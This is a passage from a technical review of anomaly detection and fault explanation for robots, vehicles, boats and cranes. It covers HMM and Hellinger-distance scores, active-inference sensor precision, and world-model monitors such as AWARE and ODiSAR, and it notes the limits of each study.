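- In the swerve around a pedestrian, the discrete signal rose and the rotation error was high. The sideways error peaked at the beginning and end of the manoeuvre, when the vehicle wobbled slightly as it straightened out.
- In the U-turn test, the vehicle drove the wrong way round for some time. The discrete signal stayed high throughout. The rotation error was high only during the two U-turns and two right-hand bends, and the acceleration error was high in three of those four places. An operator could therefore separate "wrong direction" from "wrong turn".
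- The filter did not detect the emergency stop. The vehicle had started and stopped in the same area during training, so stopping there counted as normal.

The missed stop shows how an ordinary event in the training data can cause a dangerous one to go undetected later. The evidence for the other two drives is plots that match what the vehicle did, without a detection rate for each part of the motion. The division into parts also depends on the order of estimation. The filter estimates rotation first and then acceleration from the remaining error, so it attributes an error to rotation when either could explain it.

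Slavic also used the filter to classify driving styles. Five people drove on a motorway normally, aggressively and as if sleepy. The method identified the style in 11 of 15 trips (73%), while guessing would get about five right. It seems to detect some differences in driving style, but 15 trips are too few to measure its accuracy precisely.

### From the car to the boat

The group's 2022 paper, *Graph-Powered Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Abnormality Detection in Ego-Things Network* (Thekke Kanapram, Marcenaro and colleagues), proposes another way to explain an alarm. The method trains a new model on the errors that caused the alarm, then explains the alarm by listing how the new model's states and transitions differ from the old model's. For the corridor robot, the new model might contain a state in which the left wheel turns fast while the robot moves slowly. Once the robot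 adopts the new model, the same situation no longer raises an alarm, so the operator should see the differences first.

In *Anomaly Detection for Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025), Tekulu, Krayani and colleagues from the same group extended the approach to boats. Their model combines satellite positions with the current drawn by the boat's motor. Each sensor has its own discrete states, and a higher level records which states of the two sensors occur together. Each sensor also has separate alarms at the discrete and continuous levels, so the operator can trace an alarm to the position or to the motor current.

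The test was easier than diagnosing a real fault. Tekulu and colleagues imitated a short circuit in the motor windings by adding random noise to real recordings of the current. They left the positions unchanged, so only the current sensor could deviate. A real short circuit might also slow the boat or push it off course, and both sensors would then raise an alarm. Finding the cause would require working out which alarm came first, which is a harder problem.

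### Hidden Markov models and a bounded score

A hidden Markov model, the type of model behind the clone-structured graph, can also describe what a robot is doing instead of where it is. Each hidden state is then a phase of behaviour with its own typical readings. In *HMMs for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Robots*, Azzalini, Castellini and colleagues (2020) trained one on data from a small boat that monitored water quality on Lake Garda. They chose three states using a statistical criterion that balances fit against complexity. The states corresponded to travelling up, down and to the right on the map, so people could name them easily.

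To check the boat while it runs, the method looks at the last 50 readings. It finds the most likely sequence of states, picks the most frequent one and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the readings in that state. It then compares this distribution with the normal one for the same state. For two Gaussians with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, the squared Hellinger distance is

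$$H^2 = 1 - \frac{\det(\Sigma_1)^{1/4}\det(\Sigma_2)^{1/4}}{\det(\bar\Sigma)^{1/2}}\, \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top \bar\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)\right), \qquad \bar\Sigma = \frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}$$

The fraction measures the difference in spread, and the exponent contains a squared Mahalanobis distance between the means. With a single reading and equal spreads, a shift of two standard deviations gives 0.39 and a shift of four gives 0.86. Shifts of eight and twenty both give more than 0.999.

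A threshold is easier to choose for a score between 0 and 1 than for an unbounded likelihood, but the bounded score gives all very large deviations nearly the same value. On a normal day, the likelihood score rose during the downward stretches although the boat was behaving properly, while the Hellinger score stayed low. On the one anomalous day, the Hellinger score's AUROC was 6% higher than the likelihood score's.

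Azzalini and colleagues also compare whole runs after they end. They train a second model on the new run and match each of its states to the most similar state in the normal model. The distance between the two models is

$$D = \sum_i \ell_i \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left[ H^2(b_i, b'_i) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\sqrt{a_{ij}} - \sqrt{a'_{ij}}\right)^2}\, \right]$$

Here $b_i$ is the distribution of readings in state $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and a prime marks the new run. The weight $\ell_i$ is the long-run share of time that the robot normally spends in state $i$.

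Because $D$ is a sum over states, an operator can see which state contributed most. On the anomalous day, $D$ was 0.242, compared with 0.011 on a typical normal day, and the downward state contributed 87% of the anomalous day's total. Within that state, the boat travelled more slowly than usual and its heading varied more. An operator would learn that the boat had trouble keeping a straight course on its way down, but not whether wind, weed or a weak propeller was the cause.

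The weights can make anomalies in a rare state hard to detect. State $i$ can contribute at most $\ell_i$ to the score, so if the corridor robot spends 2% of its time docking, a completely abnormal docking adds at most 0.02. A critical but brief activity therefore needs its own threshold. The method also gives both models the same number of states, so an entirely new behaviour has to be matched with an old state, whose label would then mislead the operator.

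Azzalini and colleagues ran the same comparison on a robot that looks for an elderly person at home and delivers messages. Of 149 runs, an expert had labelled four anomalous, and the comparison gave clearly higher distances to all four. In two of them, the robot had found the person in an unexpected place and changed its path accordingly. In another it had moved too fast, and in the last it had got stuck near some furniture. The first two runs were anomalous but involved no fault or failure, so a repair visit would have been unnecessary.

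### The robot that drove to the window

In *HMM-based anomaly interpretation for intelligent robots in Industry 4.0*, Castellini, Morasso and Farinelli (2022) made this kind of score readable by dividing it among the sensors. They used a Kairos, a wheeled industrial robot, in a research laboratory at the University of Verona. The robot completed two normal 32-second trips. On a third, it drove normally for 11 seconds and then headed for a window instead of its destination.

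Castellini and colleagues reduced 540 laser readings to three averages, for the left, centre and right, and added the robot's x and y position and its orientation. They assumed that these six variables vary independently within each state. The formula for $H^2$ then splits into one factor for each variable:

$$1 - H^2 = \prod_i g_i\, e^{-h_i}, \qquad h_i = \frac{(\mu_{1,i}-\mu_{2,i})^2}{4\,(\sigma_{1,i}^2+\sigma_{2,i}^2)}$$

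The factor $g_i$ compares the spreads of variable $i$ and was always close to 1 on this trip. The component $h_i$ grows as the variable's average moves away from normal.

The operator interface shows the robot's path on a map beside a chart of the components $h_i$. A line on the chart marks the moment shown on the map, and the operator can go back through the trip with a slider. When the anomaly began, the components for the left and centre lasers rose first. The right laser followed about two seconds later, and the x position about two seconds after that.

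The chart pointed to the lasers, but Castellini and colleagues found the likely explanation by talking to the robot's operators. They concluded that a curtain had probably covered the window during the two normal trips but not during the third. The laser would then have measured distances outside the room, and the robot drove towards what looked like unexplored space. If so, the robot failed to follow its route because its surroundings had changed, and replacing the scanner, which had no defect, would not have helped.

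The order in which the components rose fits this account but does not prove it. Each component divides a shift by the variable's normal variance. A shift of half a metre gives $h_i = 3.1$ when the standard deviation is 0.1 m in both distributions, but 0.03 when it is 1 m. The laser components could therefore have risen before the position component simply because the laser averages normally varied less. An operator who takes the first variable to rise as the cause may be misled.

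Because this formula assumes the variables are independent, it would give the two wheels in the example, which normally speed up and slow down together, the same score whether both ran fast or one ran fast and the other slow. Castellini and colleagues accept this limitation because two short trips provide too little data to estimate how the variables vary together. They report an accuracy of 95%, with every alarm correct and 88% of the anomalous moments found, but they measured this on a single anomalous trip after tuning the settings.

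### How much to trust each sensor

An active inference controller uses prediction errors both to estimate the robot's state and to move it. It does so by reducing one quantity, the free energy $F$, which is never smaller than the surprise of the sensor readings. For a robot arm, Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference*, write it as

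$$F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left( \varepsilon_i^\top P_i\, \varepsilon_i - \ln |P_i| \right) + C$$

The sum covers each sensor and the controller's predictions about its own motion. Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a residual, $C$ is a constant, and $P_i$ is the precision, or inverse variance. A sensor with small random errors has a high precision, so its readings have more influence on the estimate of the robot's state.

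An earlier version of the controller used the terms of this sum to detect faults. Each sensor (the joint angles, the joint speeds and a camera that located the hand) had its own score $\varepsilon_s^\top P_s \varepsilon_s$ and fixed threshold. When a score crossed its threshold, the controller set that sensor's precision to zero, so the faulty readings no longer affected the estimate and the arm could continue with the other sensors. This method shows the operator which sensor the controller is ignoring, and it needs no separate recovery program.

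A large score does not always belong to the faulty sensor, because all the sensors help to form the estimate from which the residuals are calculated. Suppose the corridor robot's wheel is slipping. The wheel counter puts the robot 10.3 m along the corridor and the laser puts it at 10.0 m, which is correct. If their precisions are 100 and 25, the best estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 10.3 + 25 \times 10.0}{125} = 10.24 \text{ m}$$

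The wheel's score is $100 \times 0.06^2 = 0.36$ and the laser's is $25 \times 0.24^2 = 1.44$. With a threshold of 1 for each, the controller would discard the healthy laser and rely on the slipping wheel. When only two sensors disagree in this way, the less precise one always gets the higher score.

A third source of position would help. If it has a precision of 50 and also gives 10.0 m, the wheel has the highest score, 1.65, but the third source is close at 1.47. A sudden fault is easier to locate than a gradual one, because the estimate takes time to move and at first only the faulty sensor's reading differs from it.

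### When a new goal looks like a fault

A more basic problem with the earlier controller was that it represented the goal as an expectation about how the arm would move, which always biased its estimate of the arm's position towards the target.

Suppose a joint is at rest at angle 0 when its goal changes to 1. If the sensor has a precision of 9, the goal has a precision of 1, and the estimated speed is still zero, the free energy is lowest at an estimated angle of 0.1. The sensor's residual is then −0.1, even though it correctly reads 0. Baioumy and colleagues show that the residual jumps like this each time an arm's goal changes. An arm that gets stuck against an obstacle can also cause these jumps. The earlier controller avoided most such false alarms only because its thresholds were very high, which would also have hidden small faults.

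Their unbiased controller, published in 2021, separates the two roles. It predicts the next state from the last one by assuming that the joints keep roughly the same speed:

$$\hat q_{k+1} = q_k + \dot q_k\, \Delta t, \qquad \hat{\dot q}_{k+1} = \dot q_k$$

Here $q$ is the joint angle and $\dot q$ its speed. The goal appears only in a separate action term, which compares the chosen motor command with the one an ordinary controller would give to reach the goal. A new goal therefore changes what the arm does without changing the estimate of where it is. Since the residuals no longer depend on the goal, an engineer can set the threshold from their distribution during normal operation and a tolerated false-alarm rate.

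Baioumy and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with two joints, so it still needs testing on hardware. The method covers only sensor faults. If a motor is weak but every sensor works, the sensors will agree with one another and the controller will have no basis for lowering its trust in any of them. The fault should instead cause an error in the motion prediction, but so will any fast acceleration, because the prediction assumes a steady speed.

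### Learning the trust instead of setting a threshold

A threshold forces an all-or-nothing decision. Precision learning replaces it by letting the controller adjust each precision as it runs, using the same free energy. For a single sensor reading, the terms that contain the precision are $\tfrac{1}{2}(P\varepsilon^2 - \ln P)$. Averaged over recent readings, their sum is lowest when

$$P = \frac{1}{\text{average of } \varepsilon^2}$$

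The logarithm keeps the controller from setting every precision to zero, because $-\ln P$ grows without limit as $P$ approaches zero. The average is necessary because a single residual of zero would give an infinite precision.

If the corridor robot's laser normally has residuals of about 0.1 m, its precision is 100. When combined with a second position sensor whose precision is 25, the laser has 80% of the influence on the position estimate. As dirt builds up and the residuals grow to 0.5 m, the laser's precision falls to 4 and its influence to 14%. The robot gradually relies less on the laser without anyone having to decide when it became faulty.

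The recovery no longer depends on a threshold, but an operator still needs to know about the dirt, so somebody has to decide how low the precision may fall before the robot sends a message.

Precision learning can also make a wrong judgement worse. When the controller lowers a sensor's precision, the estimate moves away from that sensor's readings, so the sensor's residuals grow and its precision falls further. In the slipping-wheel example, the laser starts with the larger residual, so it could lose nearly all its influence even though it is correct. Limiting how fast a precision can change would give the robot time to check its position against another source.

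A sensor's precision measures how well its readings agree with the rest of the model, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the sensor is faulty. If somebody moves a shelf, the laser readings will no longer match the map and the laser's precision will fall, even if the scanner is clean. A message such as "laser readings no longer fit the estimated position" would be accurate, while "laser fault" would already be a diagnosis of the cause.

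### States without a human name

The names of discrete states need the same caution. An algorithm chooses states that summarise the data well, and a person may name them afterwards. The boat's three states happened to match directions of travel. The model of the Kairos had nine states. Castellini and colleagues did not name them, and their interface shows sensor variables instead.

Named states work best when the whole scene goes through a few clear phases. Slavic's model of the underground exit learned states for "train in station" and "train not in station", and its discrete signal had an AUROC of about 0.8. The AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.63 in a second set of videos, from the station entrance, where only part of the train was visible and people moved in more complicated ways. In a third set, which showed pedestrians walking independently on an avenue, the discrete signal reached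 0.67, compared with 0.85 for the image-prediction signal. Slavic concluded that the highest level of the model is less meaningful in such scenes. A robot working in a crowded entrance hall would probably have the same difficulty, since no single state can describe twenty people each doing something different.

A state can also have a sensible name that is too broad. The underground model put people crossing in front of the camera and people leaving the platform in the same group. "Passengers present" is a fair description of that group, but an operator could not tell from it whether somebody was walking the wrong way.

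Engineers can test a state's name before operators rely on it. The purity measure that Nikzad and colleagues applied to places also works for activities, if people first label what the robot is doing on trips that weren't used to choose the names. If the robot is turning left 98% of the time it is in the state called "turning left", the alarm message can use the name. If the figure is 60%, the message should leave out the name and list the readings that deviated.

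## World models that estimate what has changed in the machine

An operator who sees a list of deviating readings still has to work out what is wrong with the machine. Some recent world models also estimate physical properties that no sensor measures directly, such as the strength of each motor, so the alarm can indicate a part to inspect.

### Prediction error on its own

The simplest monitor of this kind uses only the world model's prediction error. Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, reviewed how the parts of a world model could help to detect anomalies in autonomous driving. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tried prediction error on robots with DreamerV3, a method that trains a robot's controller on experience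 simulated by a world model. Engineers normally discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running. At every time step it predicts the next 16 observations, and once these have arrived, the monitor averages the errors:

$$e_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{i=1}^{16} \left| \hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i} \right|$$

The controller and the world model learned from the same data. Domberg and Schildbach therefore assume that if the model predicts a situation badly, the controller has not learned to handle it either.

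In one test, a simulated arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. Domberg and Schildbach then tripled the gear ratio of the elbow to imitate a sudden defect, and the smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But the error had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the run, while the arm was working normally. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the defect would also have raised a false alarm at that peak.

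The errors of the individual variables were more useful. The largest was in the elbow's rotation speed, where the defect was. The fingertip sensors also deviated because the ball was bouncing around in the hand, while the neighbouring joints showed little or no change. When Domberg and Schildbach instead raised gravity by 50% for a simulated walking figure, several parts of the body deviated. They found that global changes often cause small errors in many variables, while local changes often cause larger errors in a few. Some changes were noticeable in single variables but not in the average.

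This pattern suggests how widespread a change is, but not what caused it. Domberg and Schildbach also hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick, and the error peaked clearly. A gust of wind or a damaged propeller might produce a similar peak. Even without a fault, the quadcopter's vertical speed differed from the prediction throughout the flight, probably because the real machine climbed more slowly than the simulated one used for training.

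*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) defines a novelty as a sudden change in what the robot observes or in how its surroundings respond to its actions. It uses a single prediction error to detect both. Domberg and Schildbach conclude that the error does not show the source of a deviation or how much it matters, and that somebody has to add knowledge of the task. In a car, for example, they would give sideways errors more weight than forward ones, because a car can't correct its sideways position directly.

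### Estimating properties that no sensor measures

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis et al., 2026) added an estimate of the machine's physical properties to the world model. AWARE was designed for ports, factories and power plants where the machines lack suitable sensors or security rules forbid access to them, so it can work from external cameras alone. The test machine was a robotic crane with three motors. One rotates the boom, one raises and lowers it, and one winds the cable from which the payload swings.

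AWARE divides everything that might change into modelled and unmodelled properties. The crane has seven modelled properties, which are the maximum speed and rotor inertia of each motor and the mass of the payload. Everything else is unmodelled, including a blow to the payload.

All the training takes place in simulation:

1. The simulator picks random values for the seven properties. Each motor's maximum speed, for example, lies between 50% and 150% of its calibrated value. Engineers call this domain randomisation. It means that they don't need to know the real crane's exact properties, only a plausible range.
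2. A "teacher" network receives the true values and converts them into a list of latent numbers, $z$.
3. The world model predicts the crane's next state from $z$, the last 64 time steps and the current command. Its errors train both the world model and the teacher, so $z$ comes to contain whatever information about the motors and payload helps prediction.
4. A "student" network learns to estimate the same $z$ from the 64 time steps alone. Training minimises the squared difference between the student's estimate and the teacher's:

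$$\left\lVert\, g(\text{past states and commands}) - h(\text{true properties}) \,\right\rVert^2$$

5. A decoder learns to turn the estimated $z$ back into the seven properties.

Only the student runs on the real crane, because the teacher needs the true values and nobody can supply them there. The student can estimate these values from several seconds of commands and movements, because a weak motor moves the crane less for the same command.

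The simulator already has the seven properties, so Beddow and colleagues tested whether the latent numbers were necessary. With good measurements, feeding the properties straight into one version of the world model lowered the average precision of its prediction-error score from 0.90 to 0.71.

### A score for the motors and a score for the rest

Before monitoring starts, engineers record some normal runs to establish the usual latent numbers and prediction errors. AWARE then computes two anomaly scores, each a Mahalanobis distance from those normal runs.

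The latent score measures how far the student's current estimate of $z$ lies from its normal value. It should respond to changes in the modelled properties. The prediction score does the same for the world model's recent errors, and it should also respond to unmodelled events. To compute these errors, AWARE divides each one by the spread $\hat\sigma$ that the world model gave with its prediction, and averages over the last $N = 20$ steps:

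$$e_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=t-N}^{t-1} \frac{\left| s_{k+1} - \hat{s}_{k+1} \right|}{\hat{\sigma}_{k+1}}$$

An error therefore counts for less when the model's prediction was uncertain. AWARE raises an alarm if either score crosses its own threshold.

The world model uses the normal value of $z$, not the current estimate, when computing the prediction score. Suppose the corridor robot's motors weaken to 70% of their strength, so it moves at 0.7 m/s when commanded to move at 1 m/s. With the normal $z$, the model predicts 1 m/s and the error is 0.3 m/s. With an updated $z$, it would correctly predict 0.7 m/s, leaving no error to indicate the fault. When Beddow and colleagues tried the updated $z$ on the crane, average precision fell from 0.90 to 0.81 with good measurements.

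### The crane experiment

Five people operated the real crane, moving its payload through randomly chosen points. Beddow and colleagues recorded 240 runs: 80 normal ones, 40 in which something struck the payload or cable, and 120 in which they slowed or stopped one of the motors. For each motor, they recorded ten runs at each of 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its normal speed.

The researchers measured every run in two ways at once. One method combined motion-capture cameras with the crane's motor sensors and joystick readings, and the other used only ordinary cameras, which gave much noisier data. An anomalous run counted as detected only if an alarm occurred during the anomaly, and a normal run counted as correct only if it had no alarm.

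| Detector | Average precision, motion capture | Average precision, cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| AWARE, both scores | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| AWARE, prediction score only | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| AWARE, latent score only | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Robotic World Model, the strongest competitor | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Plain world model, prediction error only | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Random signal | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With motion capture, AWARE is only slightly better than its strongest competitor. Its advantage is much larger with cameras only, where the prediction score loses nearly half its precision and the latent score loses little. The latent score is probably steadier because it reflects a pattern over 64 time steps, while the prediction score depends on shorter-term errors. A robot with good sensors of its own would therefore gain little in detection from AWARE and would benefit mainly from the decoder.

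The two scores mostly detected different anomalies. The latent score detected motors running at 75% and 50% of normal speed, and the prediction score was far better at detecting collisions. The prediction score detected more cases as a motor got weaker. But the latent score detected fewer runs with a stopped motor than with one at 25% speed, although a stopped motor is the more serious fault. A high prediction score with a low latent score could indicate either a collision or a stopped motor, so an operator can't conclude from it that the motors are sound.

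Beddow and colleagues deliberately excluded runs in which the cameras failed, for example because something blocked the view or the payload left the picture. This made the experiment a cleaner test of detecting changes in the crane, but it left out an important source of misdiagnosis. On the corridor robot, dirt on the scanner could distort the measured motion, and the student network's output might then wrongly indicate a weak motor.

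### Naming the weak motor

In the runs with a slowed motor, the decoder identified that motor 93.3% of the time with motion capture and 88.0% with cameras only. Guessing among the three motors would be right a third of the time. The strength estimates were less accurate, with average errors of 16.7 percentage points with motion capture and 18.1 with cameras only, so a motor at 75% could easily appear as 60% or 90%. These results are good enough to decide which motor a technician should inspect first, but not how much load the crane can still lift.

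The decoder was more accurate for motors at 75% and 50% than at 25% and 0%. The simulator had never produced a motor below 50%, so the networks had not been trained on the weaker ones.

The estimates also took about 80 time steps to settle after a fault began, which is four seconds at 20 measurements a second. The student's input covers the last 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds. Just after a fault, most of that history still shows a healthy motor, so a message that named a motor straight away would be unreliable. This delay matters little for gradual wear, but a crane with a swinging load may have to stop well within four seconds, so the system should raise the alarm first and name the motor later.

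The identification rates cover only runs in which a motor was slow. The decoder also produces seven numbers after a collision, and Beddow and colleagues don't report how often those numbers wrongly indicated a slow motor. An operator would need that figure too, because a technician could be sent to check a healthy motor while the cause of the collision is still there.

AWARE also assumes that normal conditions stay the same. Beddow and colleagues expect false alarms when a machine moves to new but harmless conditions, such as a mobile robot on varying terrain. If the corridor robot drove from a hard floor onto thick carpet, it would move more slowly for the same command, and the decoder might report two weak motors. Beddow and colleagues suggest updating the normal reference from time to time, or keeping separate references for the machine and its surroundings. As with maps, regular updates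 could hide slow wear.

### Detectors based on language models

Beddow and colleagues also compared AWARE with two detectors built on large pretrained models, which could in principle recognise a strange situation without learning the crane's mechanics.

In AESOP, from 2024, a program describes the crane in text, with phrases such as "slewing left slowly" or "hoist stationary", and a language model turns the description into a list of numbers. The anomaly score is the distance between this list and those from normal runs. AESOP had an average precision of 0.47 with motion capture and 0.24 with cameras only. Beddow and colleagues blame the low scores on the small language model, which they needed for speed, and on the information lost in the text. The program had only five terms for speed, from "very slow" to "very fast", so it might describe a motor the same way after the motor lost a quarter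 of its speed.

AnyAnomaly uses a vision-language model to check four video frames at a time for an anomaly that the user has described. Beddow and colleagues described the anomaly as a person handling the payload or its string. They tested AnyAnomaly only on the normal and collision runs because four frames are too few to reveal a slow motor. It missed 21 of the 40 collisions and had an average precision of 0.37. It sometimes mistook background objects for the crane, and small changes in the wording of the prompt had a large effect.

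AnyAnomaly does have one advantage for explanation, because each alarm comes with the description that the user typed in, but the user has to think of the anomaly beforehand. These results come from one machine and one way of adapting each detector, so they are weak evidence of how the detectors would handle anomalies that are easier to recognise by sight, such as a person standing where no one should be.

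### What other monitors report

Other recent monitors differ in how much information they give the operator. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) presented ODiSAR, which monitors a robot through a digital twin, a model of that particular robot that receives the robot's current data. The table compares ODiSAR with AWARE and the monitors for two-armed robots and gauge inspection.

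| Monitor | What the alarm contains | What the operator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, two-armed robots | One score | Which variables deviated, and why |
| Ho and colleagues, gauge inspection | "Known failure" or "anomaly" | Which known failure, or what kind of anomaly |
| Isaku and colleagues, ODiSAR | Up to three variables, marked confident or uncertain | What caused those variables to deviate |
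| Beddow and colleagues, AWARE | Two scores and estimates of seven properties | Whether the cause lies outside those properties |

Ward and colleagues compared the world model's uncertainty with its prediction error as ways to detect failures in real cable-handling robots. They classified 92.0% of runs correctly using uncertainty and 87.9% using prediction error. They suggest that prediction error did worse because a prediction can match the next observation by chance even in an unfamiliar situation. But the test used only seven normal runs and nine failures, so the difference could be due to chance.

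One failed run also shows why operators need to interpret an uncertainty score over time. The score rose during several harmless attempts to grasp a cable, and rose sharply before the robot dropped one. It returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of view, even though the cable was still on the floor, so an operator who looked only at the current score would have missed the failure.

Ho and colleagues connected each of the monitor's classes to an action. After a successful reading, their inspection robot waits for the next command. If the monitor reports a known failure, the robot notes the gauge and comes back to it after the others. If a distant gauge looks blurred and the monitor classifies the view as an anomaly, the robot zooms in and tries again. The "known failure" class covers gauges that are out of view, half hidden or seen from too wide an angle, but the monitor doesn't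 distinguish between these cases. Going back may help if a person was standing in the way, but not if a pipe always hides the gauge.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of score and threshold. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, prediction error in the model's latent numbers correctly classified about 91% of anomalies and 91% of successes. At the 95th percentile, this fell to 77% for anomalies and 76% for successes. Error computed from reconstructed images classified less than 50% correctly, even at the lower threshold. The pretrained image network could reconstruct failures well too, so their errors differed little from those of successes. Ho and colleagues chose the 90th-percentile threshold after comparing results on the test videos, so its accuracy on new videos may be lower.

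They also report that this score usually classified a video one to three seconds before a human observer could. But on the actual robot, one classification took about three minutes, mostly because the robot had to send the images over a network to another computer. That is fast enough for reading gauges but too slow for avoiding a collision.

### Naming the variables in a forecast

ODiSAR is designed to raise the alarm before an anomaly happens. Its network forecasts the robot's future states, and a second part of the network tries to reproduce the forecast. If the reproduction is poor, the forecast is unlike those the network learned during training. ODiSAR also repeats each forecast several times with random parts of the network switched off, and marks the result as uncertain when the repeated forecasts disagree.

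For each alarm, ODiSAR lists the variables with the largest reproduction errors. In one example from a simulated ferry, these were forward speed (0.26), sideways speed (0.22) and turning rate (0.14) over a one-minute window. Each error measures how far the forecast is from its reproduction, not from what the ferry later did. The list therefore shows which parts of the forecast were unusual, and a sensor reading that disagrees with a normal-looking forecast may not be listed.

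Isaku and colleagues tested ODiSAR in simulation on the ferry, in wind, waves and currents, and on an indoor robot with noise added to its measured movement. On the ferry, ODiSAR detected anomalies with an AUROC of 0.975 and an F1 of 0.94. Ordinary forecasting error had nearly the same AUROC, 0.954, but an F1 of only 0.64. On the indoor robot, the two methods had almost identical AUROCs. Much of ODiSAR's advantage therefore seems to come from how its thresholds were set, which affects F1 but not AUROC.

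None of these tests measured whether the lists of variables were right. The best evidence is that the ferry's roll angle and roll rate appeared often, which makes sense because wind and waves make a ship roll. For the indoor robot, the network forecast only the x and y positions, so a message listing both doesn't narrow down the cause. It would be the same whether the position data were noisy or somebody had pushed the robot aside.

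The "confident" label also needs testing. Every forecast for the indoor robot, normal or anomalous, was labelled confident, although detection was less accurate than for the ferry. Isaku and colleagues suspect that the model was overconfident.

### Tying latent variables to physical quantities

AWARE needs a decoder because the latent numbers of a world model usually have no individual meaning. Training rewards accurate predictions, and the network is free to spread one quantity, such as speed, over many numbers. A physically interpretable world model has to connect its latent numbers to named quantities. (Researchers can also search a finished control policy for features that a person could name.)

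Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, give a definition with two conditions. There must be a mapping $v$ that converts the latent state $z$ into the physical state, such as position and speed. The model's predictions must also follow the true physics:

$$v(\text{dyn}(z)) = \text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}(v(z)) \quad \text{for every } z$$

Here $\text{dyn}$ is the model's prediction step and $\text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}$ is what happens in reality. Suppose the corridor robot's latent state decodes to a position of 2.0 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s. At constant speed, the robot will be at 2.5 m one second later, so the model's predicted latent state must also decode to 2.5 m. If it decodes to 2.8 m, the label "position" fits the current state, but the model's prediction does not match the robot's motion.

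One of their four principles is to keep different kinds of information in separate parts of the latent state. A change in brightness, for instance, should affect the part that describes the image's style but not the physical part. This could help explain alarms. In the block-pushing experiment of Ward and colleagues, a recoloured block and a change in friction both raised the same score. If the separation worked, the new colour would mainly affect the style part and the friction would mainly affect the physical part, so an operator could tell a harmless colour change from a change in friction.

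Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, built models of this kind from camera images. Exact labels for position and speed are hard to obtain, so they used rough ones. Each image came with a set of approximate samples of the physical state, and training pulled the physical part of the latent state, $z_p$, towards their average $\hat\mu$ by minimising

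$$\lVert z_p - \hat{\mu} \rVert^2$$

They then replaced the usual black-box prediction step with known equations of motion:

$$\hat{z}_{t+2} = \phi(z_t, z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}; \theta)$$

Two successive states are necessary because their difference gives the speed. The form of the equation $\phi$ is fixed, and training adjusts only its unknown parameters $\theta$, such as a mass or a length.

Random errors in the labels can largely cancel out over many images, but a constant error will not. If the position sensor used for training always reads 10 cm too far to the left, the model will learn that shifted value as "position".

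Mao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, a simulated lunar lander and a small racing car. The learned parameters for the cart and the lander were close to the true values. Nobody knew the car's true parameters, so the researchers could only check whether the predictions for it were stable and plausible. In the most robust version, one network compressed the image and another extracted the physical state from the result, so neither network had to both preserve every visual detail and ignore it.

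These experiments measured prediction and parameter recovery, not fault detection. To use such a model for diagnosis, an engineer could refit $\theta$ to recent runs and compare it with the value from a healthy robot. If the equations include friction, a rise in the friction parameter would suggest a dragging wheel. Mao and colleagues explain that anything missing from the equations, such as unmodelled friction or a moving object, goes into the visual part of the latent state, which has no physical names.

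### Causes that the decoder cannot name

AWARE has the same limit. Its decoder always returns values for the seven properties it was trained on, even if the real cause is a frayed cable, a dragging brake or the wind. The student network has to represent any such change as a combination of motor speeds, inertias and payload mass, so the result may look like a precise diagnosis even when it is wrong.

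Suppose an engineer trains a decoder for the corridor robot by varying only the strength of its motors. The robot then receives a command to drive at 1.0 m/s but moves at 0.8 m/s, so the decoder estimates that the motors are at 80% strength. But worn wheels that lose 20% of their motion to slipping would produce the same speed, because $1.0 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.8$, and replacing the motors would not fix the wheels.

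A wheel-speed sensor can separate the two causes, because weak motors turn the wheels at only 0.8 m/s, while healthy motors turn slipping wheels at the full 1.0 m/s. But the training must also vary the amount of slip. Otherwise, the decoder has no output for slip, and its output will still be about the motors.

An engineer could use the world model to check the decoder's answer by running a second prediction with the current latent estimate after an alarm. Beddow and colleagues tried this estimate only as a replacement for the normal one, which made detection worse. If the robot really has weak motors, the second prediction should fit the observations. If its wheels are slipping instead, a model set to "motors at 80%" will predict a wheel speed of 0.8 m/s while the sensor measures 1.0 m/s. The error of 0.2 m/s would justify the message "no modelled cause fits". Without the wheel-speed sensor,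 both explanations would fit equally well, and the check would wrongly confirm that the motors are weak.

Engineers can also add causes to the list, but each addition makes it more likely that two causes will look alike. If the list includes both motor strength and slip, a speed of 0.8 m/s could result from weak motors, slipping wheels or both. The decoder would then need either the extra sensor or a way to report several possible causes.

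## Reading the internal features of a neural robot policy

A robot with working motors, clean sensors and a correct map can still fail if its controller chooses the wrong movement. A decoder that estimates motor strength, like the crane's, has no output for this kind of error, so researchers have begun to look for explanations inside the controller.

Many recent robot arms use a controller called a vision-language-action (VLA) policy. This large neural network takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the black bowl on the plate", and outputs the arm's next movements. Each token it processes is a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming movement. Every layer computes a list of numbers for each token, and these numbers are the policy's internal activity. In OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, a layer computes 4,096 numbers per token.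 π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence, adds a separate "action expert" network that produces the movements.

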